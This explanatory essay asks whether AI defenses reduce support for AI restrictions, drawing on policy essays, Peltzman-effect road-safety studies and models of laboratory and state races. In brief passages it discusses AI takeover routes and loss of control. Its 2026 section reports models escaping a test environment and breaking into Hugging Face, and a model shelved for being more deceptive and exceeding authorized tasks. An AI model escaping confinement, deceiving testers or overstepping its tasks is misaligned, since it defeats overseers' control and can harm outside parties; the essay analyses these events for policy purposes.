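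They concede that such transitions have been painful. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines, and government action on security could plausibly have reduced the damage. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI, and call the government's record on resilience "underwhelming." They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

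The two sides are partly describing different targets. Kapoor and Narayanan's success stories come mostly from browsers, operating systems and other software that large companies constantly update. Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for such software and worry about water plants. Both could be right. In that case, it would be excessive compensation to loosen a restriction that also protects the water supply just because browsers have become safer.

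Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), recommends resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks, but it also argues that organizations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. It cites a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The 2026 essay acknowledges that attackers don't face these delays. A hospital that takes years to adopt any new system may also take years to adopt an AI tool that protects its network. Bug bounties and ordinary patching are less affected, because they don't depend on the hospital trusting AI.

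### Using restrictions to buy time

Toner criticizes opponents of nonproliferation who show that it would be draconian and ineffective but go no further. The danger remains, and she wants governments to prepare for it during the adaptation buffer, the period before the capability is widely available.

Developers can lengthen this buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps people trying to make a bioweapon. Toner supports limited delays for this reason. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

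Her suggestions for the time gained include:

- training infrastructure operators to deal with AI-driven attacks
- building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software
- screening orders for DNA
- stockpiling protective equipment
- developing vaccines that work against many pathogens

She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch. She also warns that the buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or infrastructure might be too hard to overhaul in time.

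Toner's approach predicts that restriction and defense will reinforce each other while the buffer lasts, because the restriction gives defenders time and a deadline. The restriction stops working once the capability has spread, whether or not the defenses are ready, so what happens afterward isn't rational offsetting. A country that is halfway through its repairs at that point will suffer more attacks even if nobody has become complacent.

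Bernardi and colleagues want both restrictions and adaptation because technical safeguards fail for many reasons. Some developers leave them out, and small teams can cheaply remove them from models with published weights. Models can also leak, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request, so society needs defenses even while restrictions are in force. Restrictions also help society build these defenses, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing new systems in stages to give it more time to adapt.

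They also think that a better-adapted society could get more of the benefits of openly published models with less of the harm. Their position therefore implies that defensive investment and support for restrictions will reinforce each other at first. Later, as defenses make greater openness safe, it would be rational for some of that support to decline. A country that opened up first would be relying on defenses it had not yet built.

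Buterin favors "d/acc" (decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration), which means speeding up protective technologies more than harmful ones without giving central authorities more power. He describes a future pandemic in which most people take no special precautions at first because air filters already protect them. They are rationally offsetting the added protection, and this works in his story because the filters are effective and people put on masks when a sensor detects the virus.

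He admits that an essay he published about a year earlier proposed no specific way to slow dangerous technology. The criticism he found most compelling was that very powerful AI might arrive within a few years, before anyone could build the defenses. He discusses two measures in reply.

The milder one is legal liability. Someone harmed by an AI system could sue its user, the company that offers it or its developer. Buterin suggests adding the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, for example by hacking, during a catastrophic attack. The rule would produce hardening directly by giving owners of computers and laboratories a strong reason to secure them. He proposes owners partly because they are more likely than users to have money. That is true of cloud companies but often not of the schools and small agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about, which might be unable to pay for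 either the security or the damages.

The stronger measure is a way to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Buterin would turn to it only if convinced that liability wasn't enough. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an authorization every week. Each authorization would apply to every chip, so no government could exempt its own military. He calls both liability and the computing cut stopgaps to gain time for defense.

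The value of this pause depends on how people respond to it. Buterin thinks that a year of effort in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. His proposals therefore imply that defense and restrictions will support each other only if the pause alarms people. If it reassures them, they will waste the extra time.

### Compute limits and loss of control

Toner limits her argument to misuse. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against the risk of people losing control of AI systems, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. She is also more favorable to restrictions aimed at frontier AI. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they may reduce the number of organizations that can assemble the hundreds of thousands needed to train the most advanced models.

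When hospitals and power companies secure their networks, people who support a compute limit because of terrorist hackers have a reason to reconsider, but people who support it because a developer might lose control of its own system have much less reason to do so. If a legislature repealed the limit after a successful patching program, it would have responded to only one of the arguments for it.

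Hardening may still help somewhat with loss of control. Buterin writes that an AI could take over the world by hacking computers, creating a plague or manipulating people. Better security, medicine and protection against deception would each make one of these routes harder. Bernardi and colleagues consider a slower process in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. Patches would do little to stop this, since it doesn't require breaking into anything. They suggest responses including human approval for high-stakes decisions and audits of the systems, but make no claim about how well these would work.

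Some hardening could make a restriction harder to enforce, even if nobody's opinion of the danger changed. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to hold back each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. A data center deep underground would be harder to sabotage, so they favor formal understandings against building one. They compare these to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses.

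The reasons people give in public may also differ from their main concern. Toner often finds that supporters of nonproliferation worry at least as much about AI takeover as about misuse. She suspects that they talk about terrorists because takeover sounds "wacky." If she is right, better defenses against terrorists would weaken their public argument but leave their concern about takeover unchanged.

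### Whether promoting resilience drains support for restrictions

Among these writers, Bernardi and colleagues come closest to raising this worry. Their main concern about their own paper is that readers might take it as a call to put less emphasis on restrictions, which they still consider crucial. They add that successful adaptation shouldn't free developers to make risky release decisions. They give no evidence that readers or developers have responded in these ways.

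A stronger version of the worry combines Kapoor and Narayanan's case against lasting restrictions with their view that hardening is difficult to organize. A legislature that agrees with them can repeal a licensing rule in one vote, but hardening takes years and may never happen. Support for the restriction would then fall because of a defense that has only been proposed.

In the constructed example from the previous section, suppose that people expect a defense to stop 40 percent of the harm and loosen restrictions to match, from 0.5 to 0.3, but nobody builds the defense. Harm rises from 50 to 70, and the total, including the cost of restrictions, rises from 75 to 79. The compensation is excessive even if everyone was right about how well the defense would have worked.

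Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that the original restrictions in the example stop half the harm, whereas a rule that delays attackers by only a few months may stop much less over time, so society would lose less by dropping it. They also make the opposite prediction about politics, expecting governments that neglect resilience to end up with more restrictions. Researchers could test the two accounts by checking whether legislators became more or less willing to restrict AI where governments announced resilience programs and then failed to fund them.

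## The Peltzman effect: how much people offset safety devices

Road safety researchers have measured how much of a device's benefit people give back. Their estimates range from almost nothing to more than the whole benefit, depending on the device. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Science Serving Society, 1991) puts such results on a single scale:

actual gain in safety = (1 + f) × expected gain

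The expected gain is what engineers predict assuming nobody changes their behavior. If f is 0, people don't react to the device. If f is −0.4, they offset 40 percent of the gain, and if it is −1, they offset all of it. Below −1 the device does net harm, and above 0 people become more careful. In the constructed example, where people correctly judged that a defense stops 40 percent of the harm, f was −0.6.

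### Peltzman's study and its critics

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required car manufacturers to install seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes, energy-absorbing steering columns and windshields that resist penetration. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman asked whether these devices had saved lives. He expected drivers to respond by going faster, as in the airbag example from Vrolix. His theory predicts that drivers will offset some of the added safety, but it doesn't predict how much, so he estimated the amount from American accident records for 1947 to 1972.

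Peltzman estimated how the death rate before regulation had varied with income, alcohol, speed, young drivers, the cost of accidents and time. He then used this relationship to project deaths in later years without the new rules, and compared the projection with actual deaths. He concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023).

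However, Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that in Peltzman's results, deaths fell among people in cars but rose among pedestrians and motorcyclists, and accidents that damaged property became more common. One would expect this pattern if drivers of safer cars crashed more often, since a padded dashboard doesn't protect pedestrians. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a monograph from December 1975, Peltzman was more guarded and claimed only "some increase in driver risk-taking."

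The method's weak point is its projection of deaths without the devices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that growing truck traffic would have pushed deaths to 55,000 in some year without the devices, but the equation misses this growth and projects 50,000. If 50,000 people die, the comparison shows no benefit, even though the devices saved 5,000 lives.

In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) extended the data to 1981 and added factors including truck traffic, average car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel the lives saved inside cars. They wrote that the engineering effects "appear to swamp" drivers' response. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and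 found little or no offsetting.

Peltzman had supposed that drivers hurry partly to gain more time for earning money. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, argued that the evidence did not support this theory and that Peltzman had left out data showing that the standards worked. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, analyzed 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, taking account of each vehicle's type, its age and the rules that applied to it. He estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

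The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman's. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people adjust their behavior to reach a target level of risk, so in the long run f is close to −1 for any device that leaves the target unchanged. Supporters cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, presumably because nervous drivers took more care, but accident rates returned to their old level within a year. The Swedish case shows that drivers respond to danger they perceive, but not that they offset every safety improvement. Robertson's estimate would be hard to explain if they did.

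### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws allow a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. A driver's belt doesn't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so if more of them die after drivers start wearing belts, careless driving is a likely cause.

Some studies did find more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Vrolix describes a study by Evans and Graham of all 50 states from 1975 to 1987, in which seat belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8 percent. But in states where the police could fine unbelted drivers only after stopping them for something else, deaths rose by 8.7 percent among pedestrians and 14.3 percent among cyclists.

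These percentages make the offset look larger than it is. In the 1980s and 1990s, roughly 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died on American roads each year. An 8 percent fall in deaths among occupants would save 2,800 lives, while a 14.3 percent rise among everyone else would add about 700 deaths. On these figures, drivers offset at most a quarter of the benefit.

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, doubted that drivers had offset even that much of the safety gain. They used data on actual belt use in the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. When they isolated the changes in belt use that came from new laws, they found no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside cars. In a simple comparison, these deaths were about 0.16 percent higher where belt use was 1 percent higher, as Peltzman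 would predict, but dangerous roads may cause both the deaths and the belt use. When Cohen and Einav compared each state only with itself over time, higher belt use was associated with fewer of these deaths.

The margin of error in Cohen and Einav's estimate still allows for some compensation. Among occupants, a 1 percent rise in belt use cut deaths by about 0.13 percent. If the true effect on other people were at the unfavorable end of the 95 percent range, added deaths among them would offset about a fifth of the lives saved. In one version of the analysis, deaths outside cars rose by roughly 9 percent under laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. This unexplained rise disappeared when Cohen and Einav changed the form of the equation.

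Anderson and colleagues replicated the study's estimates for car occupants and added 22 years of data in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2023). They found that the stricter laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent, according to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a database of replications. This is good evidence that the laws save lives, but weaker evidence about how people drive.

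Some people may compensate much more than average. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?* describes a Dutch road test in which committed non-users of seat belts agreed to wear them. They then drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. Science Serving Society reviews other field and test-track studies that found no such change, and puts f for seat belts between −0.1 and 0.2.

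### Brakes, airbags and painted crosswalks

Drivers responded much more to antilock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking during hard braking. An analysis of German crash data predicted that fitting them to every car would prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes. Researchers in Munich then randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without the system. Drivers who had it had fewer crashes of some types but more of others, and the total did not change. They seem to have become less cautious on snow and ice. The added crashes were milder than those the brakes prevented, so the system probably still reduced harm, but by less than expected.

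In another experiment, drivers waiting at an intersection decided whether to cross in front of an oncoming car. Better acceleration added half a second to their safety margin, but they used up 0.37 seconds of that, about three quarters, by accepting shorter gaps.

Vrolix reports that drivers compensate more for devices that prevent crashes than for devices that reduce injuries. A plausible reason is feedback, since drivers feel better brakes the first time they stop but can drive with an airbag for years without noticing any difference.

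Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, found a large offset for both airbags and antilock brakes. Most earlier tests used totals for whole states or cities, which can hide the behavior of drivers who have a device. Using data on individual drivers, they found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire the devices, but that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers trade the added safety for faster trips. However, they inferred the faster trips from the lack of a significant effect, and the devices may have had a benefit too small to detect.

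Painted crosswalks appear to have made pedestrians less safe. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crosswalks, but the rate per user was still about twice as high. The paint seems to have reassured pedestrians without making drivers more careful. Overrated weak defenses also did the most damage in the constructed example.

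### Motor racing

The economist Russell Sobel studied NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, because he could observe the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer (Insurance Journal, *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007). *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) used race records from 1972 to 1993, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Drivers had more accidents but were less likely to be injured, according to the summary in New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*

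*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found the same combination after a rule required drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, while accidents per race rose. The extra accidents also put spectators and pit crews, whom the restraint did not protect, in more danger.

The blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014) reports figures from Andrew Maness, who studied 662 races between 1994 and 2013. He found that a 10 percent improvement in driver safety increased recklessness by as much as 3.8 percent. The restraint, softer track barriers and a redesigned car together led to 3.6 percent more wrecked vehicles. Drivers clearly offset some of the added safety, but far from all of it, even though racing drivers have an unusually strong motive to turn safety into speed.

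### Child-resistant caps and the lulling effect

In 1972, the US government required protective caps on aspirin and some other drugs. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found that the caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings, and the trend in children swallowing other painkillers turned upward. Some parents left the caps off because they were hard to open, and others may have stored "childproof" bottles within a child's reach. Viscusi concluded that parents had become less careful with medicines in general, including those without the new caps, and called this the "lulling effect."

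The argument has the same weakness as Peltzman's, because it depends on an estimate of how many poisonings would have happened without the rule. The rule's effect is also hard to isolate. Aspirin swallowing among young children fell 41 percent between 1972 and 1975, but manufacturers had begun limiting the number of tablets in a bottle of children's aspirin at nearly the same time.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) came to a very different conclusion about deaths. Its *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that the caps on aspirin and prescription medicines saved about 700 children, after accounting for changes in consumption and the general decline in accidental deaths among children. However, the agency was judging its own program, and in its press release, *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993), it said only that the caps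 "may have saved" that many. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, Viscusi (1985) looked at the agency's wider work and found no clear evidence of a significant benefit.

Both sides could be partly right, since children could swallow pills more often and still die less often. For AI, the claim about medicines without the new caps matters most, because it describes people trusting a safeguard beyond what it covered, a mistake that Nganje and colleagues suspected meat buyers of making too.

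### Helmets and masks

Research on bicycle helmets is similarly mixed, but full compensation looks unlikely. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a study of Israeli police records, cites a meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies and found fewer injuries among helmeted cyclists and limited evidence of any negative effect. One study found that helmets had no effect on riding speed, while another found that men rode faster with a helmet and women did not.

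Some safety measures lead people to take more care in other ways. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe delivery drivers working toward a safe-driving target. Drivers who had chosen the target themselves also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more. Garza and colleagues also cite a study from early in the pandemic in which people who chose to wear masks outdoors stayed farther from others.

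The mask result seems to contradict the Paris experiment by Aranguren and colleagues, in which pedestrians stood closer to a masked stranger. This may be because people in the other study chose whether to wear a mask, and cautious people were more likely both to wear one and to keep their distance. In Paris, the experimenters decided who wore a mask. Prior differences in caution are less likely to explain the delivery drivers' behavior if the two groups of drivers were otherwise alike. Garza and colleagues think that people who feel they have chosen a safe behavior start to behave more safely in other ways. If so, voters who campaigned for an AI defense might also become more willing to support restrictions.

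### Hedlund's conditions applied to AI

In a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention researchers, Hedlund surveyed the evidence for and against risk compensation. According to Vrolix's summary, Hedlund held that four conditions make it likely: people notice the measure, it affects them physically or mentally, they have a motive to change their behavior, and they are free to do so. Antilock brakes meet all four conditions, but side beams hidden in a car door fail the first because most drivers don't know they are there.

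The first condition may be too strict. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) fitted an eye tracker to either a helmet or a baseball cap and told participants only about the eye tracker. Those wearing the helmet took more risks in laboratory tasks that a helmet could not make safer. This is one laboratory study, but it suggests that signs of protection can affect people who don't think of themselves as protected.

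**Voters** will not notice most hardening. Software that updates itself overnight is as easy to overlook as the beam in a car door. A televised launch of a national defense program is much more visible and may make AI seem less dangerous, but few voters have a strong motive to act on that feeling. A driver who speeds arrives earlier. A voter is free to turn against a licensing rule, but has almost no individual control over the policy and would get at most a small share of any benefit from repeal.

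Voters also get little feedback on how well a country's cyber defenses work, so any change in their views will depend heavily on news coverage. Swedish drivers, by contrast, learned within a year how dangerous the new traffic pattern was because they drove in it every day. Voters may react less than drivers do, but their reactions are also less likely to match the defenses' true effect.

**Legislators** hear more about new defenses, from officials and lobbyists. A defense affects them if it makes a vote against restrictions easier to justify, and donors or local employers may give them a reason to vote that way. But party leaders and a crowded calendar limit which bills they can vote on. The history of seat-belt laws suggests that these limits matter a great deal. Cohen and Einav cite a government survey of how states passed the laws. Timing depended largely on governors' priorities and competition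 from other bills, and high death tolls were not among the influences listed in the survey. Opponents argued mainly about individual rights and discriminatory policing. If legislators paid so little attention to the level of danger when they adopted a restriction, a fall in danger may not be what leads them to repeal one.

**Owners of computer networks** are the closest match to drivers. An owner chooses the defensive tool, can watch it block attacks, and saves money by cutting other precautions. Regulators or insurers may limit these cuts, for example by requiring regular patches. The comparison with antilock brakes is imperfect because a taxi driver knows about a crash immediately, while an owner may not discover a break-in for months. An owner who cuts precautions too far could therefore take longer than a driver to correct the mistake.

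## AI developers who use added safety to release more capable systems

Developers can respond to added safety without any change in the law, by releasing a model sooner, offering it to more people or building a more capable one. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as a possible example. This method trains a model to give answers that people approve of. It makes AI more reliable, so it may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing models they would otherwise have held back.

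### One laboratory without rivals

In Trammell's model, people outside a laboratory first do an amount of safety work, S. The laboratory then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe. The chance of survival is

P = exp(−C/S)

The laboratory values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is the value it places on life without the new system. It chooses C to maximize

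(C + k) × exp(−C/S)

One more unit of capability raises the first factor by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the second by 1/S. The laboratory does best where the two are equal, at C = S − k, or at C = 0 if S is smaller than k. With k = 1, the results are:

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Survival | Survival if C cannot exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
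| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 69% |

Without a ceiling on C, more safety work makes catastrophe more likely. If the laboratory kept C at 1 while S rose from 2 to 4, survival would rise from 61 to 78 percent. Because the laboratory raises C, survival instead falls to 47 percent. On the scale used for road safety devices, f is about −1.8, well beyond full compensation.

The laboratory's choice makes sense by its own standards, because its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9. Doubling safety work (S) lets it double capability (C) at the same risk. If k is 0, it does so, and the chance of survival stays at 37 percent whatever S is. If k is positive, a laboratory with little safety work limits C to protect what it already has. When S doubles, it becomes less cautious and more than doubles C, so the chance of survival falls. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative,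 meaning that the laboratory considers life without AI worse than extinction.

Other people may value life without AI more highly. Suppose someone benefits from AI as much as the laboratory does but has a k of 4. When S rises from 1 to 4, that person's expected payoff falls from 4 to 3.3, so the laboratory's offsetting harms them even though it is rational for the laboratory.

Trammell compares the result with the history of flight. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Early safety improvements made flying common enough for many people to die in crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines did not offset them by flying more recklessly, because passengers would gain little from it.

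The last column of the table shows the same turn. Once C reaches its ceiling of 3, increases in C no longer offset further safety work, and survival rises to 69 percent. Technology, customers' needs or a law could set such a ceiling. A legal limit of 3 would make no difference at S = 4 but would raise survival by 27 percentage points at S = 8, so restriction and defense are complements in this case. The laboratory would also have more reason to oppose the limit as safety improved, because at S = 8 repeal would raise its expected payoff from 2.7 to 3.3.

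Misjudging the danger lowers the chance of survival, which still falls as S rises. If the laboratory believes outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they really have, the chance of survival is 37 percent at S = 1, 22 percent at S = 2 and 17 percent at S = 4.

Whether this applies to AI depends on how much developers are holding back. One commenter on Trammell's essay argued that developers showed no "meaningful restraint", so safety work would not make them go faster. Trammell guessed that this was mostly true when he wrote but might well change as AI became more dangerous. He also thinks compensation usually offsets only part of the safety gain, in part because it comes with a delay, and he does not claim to know how large it is in AI.

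### Developers with rivals

Competition gives a developer another reason to offset a safety gain by releasing a more capable system. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states racing to deploy a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait and perhaps learn more, or deploy a version of the technology. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides. Each state's willingness to take that risk depends on "enmity", meaning how much it would lose if the other side won.

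In one of their examples, one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low. What the two states do depends on the chance that a state causes a disaster each time it deploys the most powerful version it can build:

- **Above about 20 percent:** neither deploys anything while one is ahead. If they draw level, they deploy a weaker version.
- **Between about 17 and 20 percent:** the leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits. If they draw level, both deploy their most powerful version.
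- **Below about 17 percent:** both always deploy their most powerful version.

An engineer who cuts the risk from just above one of these thresholds to just below it therefore raises the overall chance of disaster. Once the states are already deploying their most powerful versions, further safety work can only reduce that chance. Stafford and colleagues chose the numbers behind these thresholds for illustration, so the thresholds are not estimates for AI.

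Higher enmity between states never lowers the overall risk in this model, but it means that safety research reduces risk more reliably. Bitter rivals already deploy their most dangerous versions, so they have less caution to give up. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers may sometimes do better to share a safety advance only once it is large, or to work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

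Compensation looks less extreme in a related model, the safety-performance tradeoff model, which Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two colleagues developed. Modeling Cooperation built an online tool for exploring it. Competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, because companies move to riskier and more capable systems to beat their rivals. But if companies have already reached a "performance boundary", where higher performance is prohibitively expensive, safety improvements always reduce risk. That result does not account for the possibility that safety research also helps companies build more powerful systems.

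Safety work can also increase overall risk in this second model, but Modeling Cooperation calls that "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Such a reversal requires the improvement to work at every level of performance and a particular formula to determine who wins. Reversals occur more easily in Stafford and colleagues' model, perhaps because states choose among a few separate versions, so a small improvement can trigger a large jump. AI companies can widen access in stages, which makes a partial or full offset of the safety gains more plausible than a reversal.

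### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They analyzed the choices of 338 participants recruited online. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, each company chose either Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

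The winner received a bonus worth £2, but could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent chance.

Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time whether the maximum was 60 percent or 90 percent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90 percent. Participants' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices.

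The group with a maximum of 10 percent, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, more often than the group with the 60 percent maximum. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the summary statistics and the text agree on this one.) If behavior had not changed, lowering the maximum from 60 to 10 percent would have cut an average player's chance of a setback after winning from about 33 to 5.6 percent. With the extra Unsafe choices it fell to 6.4 percent, so they offset only about 3 percent of the benefit. Even this small response may not be real, because about 69 percent of the later group came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the group with the 60 percent maximum, and the difference in Unsafe choices was not statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for nationality and other factors.

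Rivals seemed to matter more than the level of risk. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to choose it more than those in the lead. However, the researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much more safely people would have played without one. A setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI accident could also hurt people outside the race.

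### Safety that postpones failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could do harm even if developers don't become more reckless. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. It would be kinder to refuse, because she would then break a few bones instead of dying. For AI, the argument has four premises:

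1. A safety failure will certainly happen. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
3. Safety measures make AI likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

The argument works only if its first premise is very nearly true. Suppose a failure without a safeguard would cause 10 units of damage, and the safeguard delays it until it would cause 12. If the safeguard also has a 30 percent chance of preventing failure, expected damage falls to 8.4 units. If that chance is only 10 percent, expected damage rises to 10.8. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep up with danger, because safety depends on fallible people and requires precision, while causing damage requires neither. These are good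 reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain.

The second premise ranks outcomes by the size of the first failure, although later failures matter too. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. If the village is saved, the first successful attack is the larger one on the town, but saving the village still saves 2,000 people. An early, small failure is worth accepting only if it makes later ones less likely or less severe. Cappelen and colleagues reply to this objection that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless, but they accept that the overall effect is complicated in such cases.

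They object less to measures that limit damage. They don't oppose developing antivirals against an AI-made virus, unless that work encourages companies to build powerful systems faster. In their climbing analogy, handles fixed to the cliff could be a great idea, because the climber could grab them to slow her fall. Much public hardening resembles those handles. For example, a hospital with good backups loses less in an attack, however powerful the attacker's model is. The argument applies to such hardening only if developers speed up in response, a question that Trammell's model addresses.

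The argument also gives some support to restrictions, since limiting AI capabilities would limit the harm from a failure, just as staying at four feet keeps a climber from a fatal fall. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and limits on hardware as possible consequences of their view.

### Releases and pauses in 2026

Developers' own policies link safeguards to capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had dangerous weapons knowledge. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after an early warning about chemical and biological risks. Under such policies, some risk compensation is intended, because a company that builds good enough safeguards may release a model it would otherwise have to withhold.

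The clearest case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, rated it the company's first model at the Critical level of cyber capability, which requires stronger safeguards before release. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and cited stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the safeguards included stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring.

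Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers the model's most advanced cyber functions. The Bulgarian newspaper Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* added that the public version refuses tasks such as writing working exploits, and that OpenAI plans to give vetted security specialists looser access over time. In Trammell's terms, the company raised C overall but capped its most dangerous part. The safeguards made the release possible under OpenAI's policy, but that doesn't show whether total risk rose or fell.

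OpenAI also slowed down several times that year. In July, its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later. The company then paused new model training for two weeks to add monitoring and better isolate its tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards.

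In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* also mentioned a temporary halt in training some of the company's most advanced models.

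These decisions are consistent with compensation. In Trammell's model, a laboratory that discovers it has less safety than it thought should choose a lower C. OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch also weakens the objection that developers show no restraint. If its engineers correct the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, the company will have a reason to release that model or a more capable one. Compensation is therefore more plausible now than it was when developers held little back.

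The July break-in was far too small to count as a failure in Cappelen and colleagues' sense, but it shows a problem with their climber analogy. A fall ends the climb, whereas OpenAI paused, added safeguards and released a more capable model less than two months later.

### Whether outside defenses have influenced releases

OpenAI justified Astra's release by pointing to safeguards that OpenAI controls, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Neither explanation depends on hospitals or software companies having become harder to attack. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview partly because outside defenses were weak. There is no clear example yet of a developer releasing a model because those defenses had improved.

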